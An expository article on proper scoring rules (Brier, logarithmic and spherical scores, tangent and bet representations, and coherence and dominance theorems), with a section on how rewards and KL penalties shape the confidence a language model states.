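# Proper scoring rules and when a reported probability equals the agent's credence

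## Credences, reports and scores

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a number. Meteorologists use scoring rules to compare forecasts, economists use them to find out what people believe, and statisticians use them to fit models to data. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) review these uses and mention two public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, that score their users with such rules. A scoring rule is proper when no other report gives a forecaster a higher expected score than the probability she actually believes.

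Suppose a forecaster believes that rain tomorrow is 70% likely, and someone asks her for a probability. She can report 70%, but she can also report 95% because bold forecasts attract attention, or 50% because nobody blames a forecaster for saying 50%. The person asking can observe only her report and whether it rains, so any payment he offers to get her to report what she believes has to depend on those two things alone.

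Her credence, p, is her degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. Savage (1949), in *Psychological Probabilities*, described probability in this sense as a measure of someone's "personal mental degree of certainty" that an event will take place. The number she states is her report, r. The outcome, y, is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Her report is honest if r equals p when she makes it. Otherwise she is hedging, a meteorologists' term that Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, define as stating a probability that differs from one's belief. They also warn against the common mistake of calling p the "true probability" of the event. Two forecasters with different information can hold different credences about the same rain, and both can report honestly.

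A scoring rule S assigns a reward S(r, y) to each pair of report and outcome. When the forecaster chooses r she does not yet know y, so she has to weigh the two possible rewards by her own credence:

expected score = p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0).

In this formula, p is fixed and the forecaster chooses r, so the question about the 70% forecaster becomes which value of r maximizes the expression.

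### An obvious reward that fails

The simplest rule, the linear score, pays a forecaster the probability she gave to what happened. If she says 0.7 for rain, she gets 0.70 if it rains and 0.30 if it stays dry, so putting more probability on the truth earns her more money. At a credence of 0.7, the rule pays as follows.

| Report | Pay if it rains | Pay if it stays dry | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
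| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

An honest report has a lower expected pay than an exaggerated one, and the best report is one of certainty. Her expected pay is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r), which equals (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r. This is linear in r, rising when p is above one half and falling when p is below it, so the best report is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Raising the report by 0.01 gains her a cent if it rains and loses her a cent if it does not, so if she thinks rain is the likelier outcome, she should keep raising her report until it reaches 1.

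Jolliffe and Stephenson reach the same result with the rule written as a penalty equal to the distance between report and outcome. They add that at a credence of exactly one half, every report has the same expected penalty. A forecaster at 0.51 and a forecaster at 0.99 both do best to report 1, so the payer gets only a yes-or-no forecast and can't tell how confident the forecaster was.

To stop her at 0.7, a rule must make each further increase in her report lose her more on a dry day, relative to what it gains her on a wet one. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced a rule with this feature, now called the Brier score. Written as a reward for a single yes-or-no event, it is −(r − y)², where r is the report and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is −1. Under this rule, she expects −0.21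 from reporting 0.7 and −0.30 from reporting 1. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that an agent's expected score, calculated from her own credence, is highest only when she reports that credence.

### Honest, calibrated, accurate

People often use "a good probability" to mean any of three different things, and a forecaster can have one without the others.

A report is honest if it equals the forecaster's credence, so honesty can be judged from a single forecast. Calibration compares reports with frequencies and applies only over many cases. A forecaster is calibrated at 0.7 if it rained on about 70% of the days on which she reported 0.7. Accuracy is the closeness of reports to outcomes, which the Brier score measures. On a single day, accuracy depends a good deal on luck. If a forecaster's credence in rain is 0.7 but she reports 0, her report is dishonest, yet it is perfectly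 accurate if the day turns out dry.

A forecaster can be honest but uncalibrated. Suppose she feels 90% sure of rain on each of a hundred days and reports 0.9 each time, but it rains on only sixty of them. She expected an average Brier score of −0.09 and gets −0.33. Reporting 0.6 every day would have scored −0.24, but given what she believed each morning, 0.9 was her best available report. No scoring rule can fix this on the day, but feedback can, by changing her credence. Brier gives a real example from a series of 85 rain forecasts. The stated probabilities tracked the observed frequencies to some extent, but he concluded that the forecaster ought to adjust his scale.

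The opposite case is a forecaster who is calibrated but dishonest. Suppose it rains on thirty of a hundred days. On twenty of the days his credence in rain is 0.9, and it rains on eighteen of them. On the other eighty his credence is 0.15, and it rains on twelve. But he reports the base rate, 0.3, every day. His calibration is perfect, because it rained on 30% of the days on which he said 0.3, yet none of his reports matches his credence. His average Brier score is −0.21, whereas honest reports would have earned −0.12. A payer who rewarded only calibration would reward him in full, but would learn nothing about tomorrow's weather beyond what a table of past rainfall could provide.

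Brier gave a small example of the same gap. In ten actual forecasts with three rainy days, the forecaster's varying probabilities scored −0.095 on the scale used here (Brier's own figure, a loss that runs from 0 to 2, is 0.19). A constant 0.3 would have scored −0.21, and a constant 0.2, the sort of figure one might take from climate records, −0.22. So a forecaster improves the score by telling one day from another, and improves it less by getting the general level right.

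That second credit bothers some meteorologists. A person who says 0.3 every day and a person who says 0.2 every day show equally little skill at telling days apart, so it can seem fair that they should score the same on average. This requirement is called equitability. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove, by comparing derivatives, that no score can be both equitable and proper, at least among scores that average over separate forecasts. A simpler argument reaches the same conclusion. An agent who knows only that it rains on 30% of days has a credence of 0.3. If every constant report earned the same expected score, she would have no reason to report 0.3 rather than 0.8, so the rule would not reward honesty. Jolliffe and Stephenson would give up equitability and keep propriety. That seems right for anyone who wants the forecaster's own probability, though it means that no single score separates forecasters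 with skill from those without.

A payer with good records can work out a forecaster's calibration and accuracy, but not whether her reports are honest, because he cannot observe her credences. He therefore sets the reward so that she expects to earn the most by reporting her credence, and then infers the credence from the report. This inference is only as good as the assumption that she responds to the reward as the theory supposes.

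### Where the idea came from

Brier worked at the United States Weather Bureau, and by his account meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to score forecasts. He feared that forecasters would start "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to predict the weather. His own argument for the quadratic score was about frequencies. Someone who must state the same probability on every occasion does best to state the proportion of occasions on which the event occurs. In 1952 the British statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score, which is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not.

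Waghmare and Ziegel credit a 1956 paper by John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety in the modern sense. McCarthy (1981) recalled the work in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. He had imagined paying a weatherman for advice, and wanted to motivate him both to report his "actual subjective probabilities" and to run, at his own expense, whatever experiments his employer would have wanted. McCarthy's solution amounted to selling the weatherman the business and adding a fair side bet on the weather. He also recalled that someone named Gleason had found an error in the case of two possible weather outcomes, which McCarthy had never got round to understanding.

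Hendrickson and Buehler's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971) generalised McCarthy's result using convex analysis. Leonard Savage's paper on eliciting personal probabilities appeared the same year, shortly after his death. It grew out of a decade or more of discussion with Bruno de Finetti, and it made scoring rules part of the case for treating probability as personal opinion.

Brier reasoned about how often events happen, while McCarthy and Savage reasoned about what someone believes. The formula for the expected score is the same under both interpretations, and only the source of the probability p differs. Waghmare and Ziegel use both. A forecaster with a belief does best to report that belief, and a statistical model fitted to data does best, on average over the data, when its distribution matches the one that produced the data. The statistical interpretation doesn't require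 anyone to hold a belief, and it most directly describes how developers train language models.

### Training by reward

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. In the first and longest phase of training, developers run it over a very large body of text. At each position, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise that score. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.2, the score is ln 0.2, or about −1.61; if an adjustment lifts the probability to 0.25, the score rises to about −1.39. This is Good's logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, extended from two outcomes to many thousands. Waghmare and Ziegel note that optimising it is the same as maximum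 likelihood, the most popular way of fitting a distribution to data.

Next-word prediction scores the probability a model gives to the next token. A model asked whether it will rain in Oslo tomorrow may write "70%". That figure is a verbalised confidence, a probability stated in the model's answer, and it differs from the probability with which the model produces the token "70". Next-word prediction rewards the model for writing "70%" where its training documents have "70%", whether or not it then rained in Oslo.

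Developers can score the written figure directly in a later phase of training, reinforcement learning. The model writes a whole answer, and a person, a program or a second model gives it a numerical reward. The training algorithm then raises the probability of answers that received more than the model's usual reward and lowers the probability of those that received less. Over many rounds, the model's output shifts towards answers that receive higher rewards.

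The rain forecaster's arithmetic also applies to training a language model. Suppose a model answers 70% of a large set of similar questions correctly and states a confidence with each answer. If the reward is the linear score, answers stated with 100% confidence score 0.70 on average and those stated with 70% confidence score 0.58, so training pushes the stated confidence up to certainty. If the reward is the Brier score, the averages are −0.30 and −0.21, so training pushes the stated confidence toward 70%. This process doesn't require the model to compare expected scores or to have a credence that the stated confidence could match. Whether language models have anything like a credence is a separate, empirical question.

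Most reinforcement learning on language models has involved one more ingredient. Rewards are imperfect, and a model trained hard against one can slide into strange text that happens to earn a lot. To restrain this, developers often subtract a KL penalty, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. It is a cost for moving the model's output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning began. If π(x) is the probability that the trained model gives to an output x, and π₀(x) the probability that the reference model gives to it, the training objective becomes

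average reward − β · Σ π(x) ln[π(x)/π₀(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty can change which number the model writes. Suppose that on the questions above the reference model writes "100%" four times in five and "70%" once in five, and that nothing else about its answers changes in training. Always writing "70%" would raise the average Brier reward by 0.072 but add a penalty of β times ln 5, which is 0.16 when β is 0.1. At that setting, the optimum is to write "70%" in only about 38% of answers and "100%" in the rest, even though the reward is strictly proper. When β is 0.01, the penalty for always writing "70%" falls to 0.016, and the optimum is to write "70%" in nearly all answers.

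## Why a strictly proper score makes honesty the best report

In the example with the KL penalty, the best answer moved away from "70%" even though the reward was strictly proper. Strict propriety is a property of the scoring rule alone, so its guarantee is easiest to see when the score is all the agent cares about.

Let S(r, p) = p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0) be the score that an agent with credence p expects from reporting r. When p is 1 or 0, this is the score S(r, y) for the known outcome y = p, so the notation is consistent. A rule is proper if S(p, p) ≥ S(r, p) for every credence p and every report r, and strictly proper if equality holds only when r = p.

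A flat fee of $10 per forecast is proper because no other report earns more than an honest one, but it isn't strictly proper because every other report earns the same. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a less trivial example, the zero-one score. The score is 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens, and 0 otherwise. If her credence is 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 whether she reports 0.7, 0.51 or 1. As with the linear score, the payer learns only which outcome she thinks is more likely.

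### Three strictly proper rules

Under the Brier score, the forecaster's expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) is the loss she expects because she is unsure about the weather, and it does not depend on her report r. The term (r − p)² is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes her expected loss.

For the logarithmic score, the expected reward is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its derivative with respect to r is

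p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) = (p − r)/(r(1 − r)),

which is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it. The expected reward therefore climbs until r reaches p and falls from there on. Reports of 0 and 1 need separate treatment, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. A forecaster who reports 1 loses infinitely much if the event fails to happen, so she should do so only if her credence is also 1.

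The spherical score, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to psychology in the 1960s, looks odder:

S(r, 1) = r/√(r² + (1 − r)²) and S(r, 0) = (1 − r)/√(r² + (1 − r)²).

If a forecaster has credence p and reports r, her expected spherical score is the length of the arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p) times the cosine of the angle between that arrow and the arrow from the origin to (r, 1 − r). She cannot change the length, which depends on her credence, so she maximizes her expected score by making the arrows point the same way, which raises the cosine to 1. Both arrows end on the line joining (0, 1) to (1, 0), so they point the same way only when r = p. At a credence of 0.7, she expects 0.762 from reporting 0.7 and 0.700 from reporting 1.

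A payer can multiply the scores from any of these rules by a positive number, and add an amount that depends only on the outcome, without changing the best report. Waghmare and Ziegel count the resulting rule as equivalent to the original. For example, the payer can add $1 to every Brier score so that nobody ever owes him money, or pay a bonus on rainy days, because the forecaster's report does not affect whether she gets either amount.

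Dividing a proper score by an amount that depends on the outcome can make it improper. Meteorologists often use skill scores, which express a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For a single forecast with a climatological reference of 0.3, the Brier skill score is 1 − (r − y)²/(0.3 − y)², which divides the squared error by 0.49 if it rains and by only 0.09 if it does not. Errors on dry days therefore count more than five times as heavily as errors on rainy days, and a forecaster whose credence is 0.7 does best to report 0.3. Her expected skill score is 0 if she reports 0.3 and −0.76 if she honestly reports 0.7. The problem is worst for a single forecast. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1973 result by the meteorologist Allan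 Murphy that the benefit of hedging against the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### Every proper rule is a set of tangents

The three proofs use different algebra but share one geometric picture. For a fixed report r, the expected score S(r, p) is a straight line in the credence p, running from S(r, 0) at p = 0 to S(r, 1) at p = 1. Each possible report has its own line, and a forecaster with credence p maximizes expected score by choosing the report whose line is highest at p.

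Now let G(p) = S(p, p), the expected score of an honest report. If the rule is proper, no line ever rises above G, and the line for report r meets G at p = r. That line is therefore tangent to G at r. G itself is the upper edge of a family of straight lines, which makes it convex: it can curve upwards or run straight, but never curves downwards. Writing out the tangent gives

S(r, p) = G(r) + G′(r)(p − r).

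The argument also runs backwards. Start from any convex G, draw its tangent at r, and read off the heights at the two ends:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r).

A convex function never falls below its tangents, so a forecaster with credence p cannot expect more than G(p), and she expects G(p) if she reports p. If G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point, so the rule is strictly proper.

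For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), a convex curve that is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and −0.25 at p = 0.5. The tangent at p = 0.8 has a slope of 0.6. It is −0.04 at p = 1 and −0.64 at p = 0, which are the Brier scores for a report of 0.8 on a wet day and on a dry day. At p = 0.7, the tangent is −0.22 and the curve is −0.21, so a forecaster with credence 0.7 lowers their expected score by 0.01 if they report 0.8 instead of 0.7.

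The zero-one score has a V-shaped G, equal to the larger of p and 1 − p. All reports above one half share the same tangent line, the right arm of the V, so the forecaster is indifferent among them. At the corner of the V, where G has no unique slope, G′ can be the slope of any line that touches G there without rising above it.

Gneiting and Raftery prove that every regular proper rule has this form. A rule is regular if its rewards are finite, except that a forecaster who gave probability 0 to what happened may lose infinitely much. They credit the theorem for finitely many outcomes to McCarthy and Savage, though Savage called his own version "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery's version is rigorous, and at its most general it also covers forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature. With more than two outcomes, the same reasoning works with tangent planes instead of tangent lines.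 Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use this multi-outcome version in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. It also covers next-token prediction, where the possible outcomes are tokens.

Any strictly convex function G therefore gives a proper rule. For example, G(p) = p³ is strictly convex between 0 and 1, and the formulas give a reward of 3r² − 2r³ if it rains and −2r³ if it stays dry. This rule treats high and low probabilities differently. Reporting 0.8 with a credence of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.023, while reporting 0.2 with a credence of 0.1 lowers it by only 0.005. Gneiting and Raftery report that the statistician Robert Winkler called for asymmetric rules, arguing that symmetric ones do not always reward forecasting skill appropriately.

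One might narrow the choice further by requiring the score to depend only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. This rules out nothing for a yes-or-no event, because one probability fixes the other. For forecasts of a continuous quantity, José Bernardo showed in 1979 that, under some regularity conditions, only the logarithmic score and its equivalents meet this requirement. Atmospheric scientists have objected to the requirement, arguing that a forecaster who put most of her probability on 20 degrees deserves some credit when the temperature turns out to be 21.

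### Scores as bets

Propriety also fixes the terms on which a forecaster can raise her report. Suppose that she moves it up slightly from t. She gains something if it rains and loses something if it does not. If her credence happens to be t, then the honest report is already best, so a tiny move must gain her nothing on average:

t × (gain if it rains) = (1 − t) × (loss if it stays dry).

The ratio of the gain to the loss must therefore be (1 − t) to t. For differentiable rules, *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) uses this to write the gain as (1 − t)m(t) and the loss as t · m(t), where m(t) is a positive weight.

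These are the terms of a bet in which someone pays t for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, gaining 1 − t if it rains and losing t if it doesn't. The weight m(t) is the number of tickets on sale at that price. The linear score fails because its gain and loss are equal at every t, which is fair only when t is one half.

A proper score therefore amounts to a collection of small bets, with a separate bet at each price from 0 to 1. Reporting r means buying every ticket priced below r and refusing the rest. A forecaster with credence p expects to make p − q on a ticket priced at q. If she reports honestly, she buys exactly the tickets that she expects to profit from. If she reports more than p, she also buys some that she thinks are overpriced, and if she reports less, she passes up some bargains. Her expected loss from a report above p is

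∫ (q − p) m(q) dq, taken over prices q from p to r,

and the loss from a report below p is the matching integral of (p − q)m(q) from r to p.

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that collections of bets like this can represent all proper scoring rules, given mild conditions on how the rule behaves at jumps and at the ends of the scale. The weight may be spread smoothly across prices or concentrated on a single price. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of prices, however short, carries some weight. If any interval carries none, the forecaster can move her report within it without changing her score.

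When G is smooth, m is its second derivative, so a rule puts most weight on the prices where G curves most sharply. Gneiting and Raftery's 2005 text has a minus sign in front of the second derivative, which must be a slip because it would make the weights negative for a convex G.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a simple bet that matches the Brier score. A ticket pays $2 if it rains, and its price is random, with every value from $0 to $2 equally likely. The forecaster names r in advance and buys the ticket only if the price is below 2r dollars. Her average profit over the possible prices is 2ry − r² dollars, where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Since y² = y, this equals −(r − y)² + y, which is her Brier score plus a dollar if it rains, whatever she reports.

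The bet also explains the 0.01 difference in expected score. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 thinks the ticket is worth $1.40. If she reports 0.8, she will also buy at prices between $1.40 and $1.60. The price has a 10% chance of falling in that range, and when it does she overpays by an average of 10 cents, so the false report costs her one cent on average.

Levinstein is interested in what a credence is worth to someone who has to act on it. In his example, Alice must decide whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, her payoff is −1 in rain and −2 in dry weather. If she leaves it at home, the payoffs are −4 and 0. With credence x in rain, she expects x − 2 from taking the umbrella and −4x from leaving it, so she should take it when x is above 2/5. Credences of 0.45 and 0.95 lead her to the same choice, so scoring her by the resulting payoff gives a rule that is proper but not strictly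 proper. This rule puts all its weight on the cutoff of 2/5. If she might face any cutoff between 0 and 1, averaging over them gives a strictly proper rule.

On this view, the right scoring rule depends on the decisions someone expects to face. The Brier score gives every cutoff the same weight, 2 on the scale used here. The logarithmic score gives a cutoff q the weight 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at one half and about 101 at 0.01. It suits someone whose important decisions depend on whether an event is very unlikely or merely unlikely. The spherical score gives it the weight 1/(2q² − 2q + 1)^(3/2), which is about 2.8 at one half and falls to 1 at the ends. It suits someone who mostly needs to know which of two outcomes is likelier.

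Bruno de Finetti had connected scores and bets much earlier by reaching the same concept of coherence from an argument about gambling and from one about the quadratic score. Coherence means roughly that a person's probabilities obey the laws of probability. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane describe this history in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* and give conditions under which another strictly proper rule can replace the quadratic score.

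An improper rule can favour incoherent credences. Levinstein considers a random draw from an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. If the penalty is the sum of the distances between each credence and the truth, a person with a credence of 1/3 in each colour gets a penalty of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn. A person with a credence of 0 in each colour gets a penalty of only 1, even though one of the balls is certain to be drawn. Squaring the distances reverses the order, with a penalty of 2/3 for the first person and 1 for the second.

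### What a false report costs

In terms of tangents, the expected cost of reporting r on credence p is the gap at p between the curve G and the line that touches it at r. For the Brier score the gap is (r − p)². For the logarithmic score it is

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − r)],

the same Kullback–Leibler quantity that appears in the KL penalty, here measuring how far the report is from the credence.

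| Credence | Report | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost | Spherical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.0001 | 0.00024 | 0.00011 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.090 | infinite | 0.062 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.00005 |

The payer can multiply any rule by a constant, so comparisons down a column mean more than comparisons across a row. Under the Brier score, an agent who believes 0.01 and reports 0.0001 loses about as much expected score as one who believes 0.7 and reports 0.71. Under the logarithmic score, the first agent loses about 150 times as much as the second.

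Under all three rules, small misstatements barely lower the expected score. Near the honest report, the expected loss is roughly half the weight m(p) times the square of the error, so an error one-tenth as large loses about one-hundredth as much. If a payer offers $100 times the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 0.7 loses an expected dollar by reporting 0.8 and an expected cent by reporting 0.71. The honest report is still her unique best choice, but for a cent she may not bother to work out whether she believes 0.70 or 0.71, and almost any other consideration could change her report. The payer can strengthen the incentive by multiplying the reward, at his own expense, but this does not change the incentive's relative strength at different probabilities.

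A score can reasonably penalize some errors only slightly. Levinstein observes that a credence of 0.01 that his house will burn down this year differs greatly in practice from one of 0.0001, because at 0.01 he would pay a good deal for insurance. The Brier score barely distinguishes the two. But he would act in much the same way at one in a million as at one in ten million, and there the logarithmic score penalizes an error that makes no difference to him. Someone who wants honest reports about rare disasters has good reason to prefer the logarithmic score to the Brier score, though it fits even that purpose imperfectly.

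A strictly proper rule can give almost no incentive for honesty over most of the scale. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, study a family of rules with weights q^(α−1)(1 − q)^(β−1). Setting both parameters to 1 gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor, and setting both to 0 gives the logarithmic score. With α = 30 and β = 90, nearly all of the weight lies close to q = 0.25. A forecaster who always reports 0.85 then gets practically the same score as one who always reports 0.5, so someone with a credence of 0.85 has almost no reason to report it rather than 0.5. Merkle and Steyvers call this rule "practically non-strict".

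Merkle and Steyvers also checked how much the choice of rule matters with real forecasts, using ten people who had all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events on a public forecasting site. The rankings by Brier score and logarithmic score had a correlation of only 0.15. One forecaster came third by the Brier score and last by the logarithmic score, because they tended to give extreme probabilities and some were badly wrong. Ten people is a small sample, and earlier researchers had found that the common rules give similar rankings. But Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many observations. Under every strictly proper rule, a forecaster expects an honest report to score best, but the rules differ in which mistakes they penalize more, and this may also matter when choosing a rule for training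 models.

### From propriety to honesty

Strict propriety is a property of a formula, so concluding that a particular agent's report equals its credence also requires premises about the agent and its situation. Six premises are enough. The first five make the honest report the agent's best option, and the sixth lets us infer that the agent actually chooses it. If one of them fails, the agent may still report honestly from habit or principle, but the scoring rule no longer gives the payer grounds to infer the credence from the report.

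1. The agent has one coherent credence in the event. Otherwise there is no single number p for the report to match, as with an agent that has only a range of probabilities, or several that contradict each other.

2. The agent's utility is proportional to the score, give or take a constant. The proofs maximise the expected score, and a risk-averse person paid in money maximises something else.

3. The agent has no interest besides the score. A stake in the event, a prize for the top forecaster or a reputation to protect can break this premise. In a trained model, so can a side term in the objective, or a reward for a correct answer paid together with the reward for an honest confidence.

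4. The report does not influence the event. Throughout the proofs p stays fixed while r varies. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the standard result depends on this, and they give the example of a published forecast of a bank run, which may lead depositors to withdraw their money.

5. The payer observes the outcome correctly and pays according to it. If someone misjudges the outcome, the agent does best to predict the judgement, and if nobody ever learns the outcome, there is nothing to score.

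6. The agent in fact chooses the report with the highest expected score. A person may miscalculate or not care enough to try. With a language model, it is an empirical question what training on a proper score produces, and a separate one whether the model's report matches anything that deserves the name of belief.

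## Agents without a single coherent credence

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in a proposition A and also 0.6 in not-A, and it must report both probabilities and pay the Brier loss, (r − y)², on each. If A is true, honest reports cost the agent 0.16 on A and 0.36 on not-A, for a total of 0.52. If A is false, the two amounts are swapped and the total is the same. Reporting 0.5 for both costs 0.50 either way, so the agent saves 0.02 for certain by misreporting both credences.

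The proofs that honest reporting gives the best expected score weight one outcome by p and the other by 1 − p, which assumes that the credences in A and not-A add up to 1. This agent's credences add up to 1.2, so the proofs do not apply to it.

### Sure losses from incoherence

One set of reports dominates another if its total score is better however events turn out. De Finetti studied dominance under the quadratic score, and Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove a general theorem in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. The theorem assumes that the reports concern finitely many events, that the total is the sum of the scores on the separate events, and that the rule is strictly proper and continuous, so that a slight change in a report never makes the score jump. The logarithmic score qualifies even though it can give infinite losses. Under these assumptions, every incoherent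 set of reports has a coherent set that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent set.

Predd and colleagues consider two events E and F, where E cannot happen without F, as heavy rain cannot happen without rain. Reports of 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F are incoherent because they give the narrower event the higher probability. Coherent reports of 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F dominate them, with a lower total squared error in every case: 0.17 rather than 0.205 if both events happen, 0.37 rather than 1.105 if only F does, and 1.17 rather than 1.205 if neither does.

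The proof is geometric. A pair of reports on A and not-A is a point in a square, where the corner (1, 0) represents A being true and (0, 1) represents A being false. The coherent reports form the line segment between those corners. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the segment, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to each corner by the square of the distance moved, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is the guaranteed reduction in penalty in the example. For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with the gap between a convex function and its tangent, the same gap that gives the expected loss from a false report, and a similar inequality holds.

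The other half of the theorem follows from strict propriety. An agent whose credences match a coherent set of reports expects every other set to score worse, so no other set can score at least as well in every case.

Later work has relaxed the conditions. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) recounts that Pettigrew announced a version that does not require the total score to be a sum of separate scores, that his proof had flaws, and that Nielsen and Pruss then found correct proofs. But some substitute for continuity is necessary. Pruss constructs a strictly proper rule for two outcomes whose scores lie on arcs of two different circles, with a gap between the arcs. An incoherent credence can receive a score in that gap, and then no coherent credence dominates it. Pruss also gives the weakest condition that rules out such gaps.

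### Paying for reports and grading credences

De Finetti imagined an experimenter who collects the penalty in some currency that the agent values. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler describe in *Scoring imprecise credences* how James Joyce put the same mathematics to another use in 1998. Joyce's score measures how close a credence is to the truth, and he treats closeness to the truth as good in itself. His argument involves no payment and no report that could differ from the credence. The agent's credences of 0.6 and 0.6 are further from the truth than 0.5 and 0.5 whatever the truth is, and Joyce concludes that it is irrational to have them.

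That is a conclusion about which credences an agent should have. The theorem creates a problem for a payer, who takes the agent's credences as given and wants to know what it will report. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) presents the result of Predd and colleagues as showing that it is never advantageous to submit an incoherent forecast. An agent that has incoherent credences and understands this will submit a coherent forecast instead, and the payer will have no way to tell that its credences are incoherent.

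The theorem also does not determine which coherent numbers he receives. The philosopher John Norton works out one answer in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*. Suppose exactly one of several outcomes will occur, and an agent weights the loss in each outcome by its credence in that outcome, even though the weights do not sum to 1. Dividing all the weights by their total changes the size of the weighted loss but not which report minimises it. The divided weights form a probability distribution, so a strictly proper rule makes that distribution the best report. Norton describes this as rewarding the agent for lying about its credences.

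If Norton's agent has credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 in three outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, it divides each by their sum, 1.2, and reports 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The nearest coherent point is different, because it comes from subtracting the same amount from each credence.

| Reports on X, Y, Z | Brier loss if X | Brier loss if Y or Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 (the credences) | 0.340 | 0.940 |
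| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 (rescaled) | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| 0.533, 0.233, 0.233 (nearest coherent) | 0.327 | 0.927 |

The nearest coherent reports dominate the honest ones. The rescaled reports have the smallest weighted loss, but they don't dominate the honest ones because they lose more if X occurs. A third agent might treat each question separately, weighting X by 0.6 and its failure by 0.4 when asked about X, and so on for Y and Z. It would report its credences honestly and accept a sure loss. Norton remarks that a sum weighted by incoherent credences is no longer an expectation and that its interpretation is unclear. So "maximise the expected score" has no settled meaning for an incoherent agent, and a payer can't predict the agent's report without knowing how it makes decisions.

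### Does the score presuppose probabilities?

Norton mainly targets Joyce's use of the theorem. He argues that accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer coherent credences, and that the preference comes from the choice of score. If the square in the Brier loss is replaced with a fourth power, a credence x adds (1 − x)⁴ to the loss if its outcome occurs and x⁴ if it does not. This still penalises distance from the truth. With 28 outcomes and equal credences in all of them, the loss is lowest when each credence is 1/4. These credences sum to 7, and their loss is 0.42 whichever outcome occurs, compared with 0.86 for credences of 1/28. With more than two outcomes, even an exponent of 2.01 or 1.99 makes the credences with the lowest loss incoherent. Levinstein's urn is a similar example, in which credences of zero score better than credences of 1/3 under the absolute distance.

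Norton adds that few of the scores one might find reasonable are strictly proper. Once someone has fixed the penalty for events that do not happen, strict propriety determines the penalty for events that do, up to a constant. Statisticians selected these rules because they elicit probabilities. He considers that harmless when a payer already assumes that credences are probabilities, but he thinks it makes an argument that credences must be probabilities circular.

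An earlier theorem by Dennis Lindley somewhat weakens the fourth-power example. According to Predd and colleagues, Lindley proved in 1982 that for a broad class of scores, the undominated numbers are those that some fixed transformation turns into coherent probabilities. For the fourth power, the transformation sends x to x³/(x³ + (1 − x)³), so 1/4 becomes 1/28. The strange credences are therefore ordinary probabilities on a distorted scale. But Norton could still ask why an agent should hold its credences on the undistorted scale, and Predd and colleagues agree that the transformation makes Lindley's result harder to interpret.

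Joyce's reply has changed over time. In 1998 he derived the dominance result from six conditions on a measure of accuracy. Norton objects that two of them are natural only to someone who already believes in probabilities. In 2009 Joyce conceded that his earlier conditions were not all well justified, and he argued from what philosophers call immodesty. If an agent's own credences lead it to expect that some other credences are more accurate, it has a reason not to rely on its own. Yet any coherent credences could be the right ones in some situation, as 1/6 for each face is right for a fair die. A good measure of accuracy should therefore not lead an agent with coherent credences to expect other credences to be more accurate.

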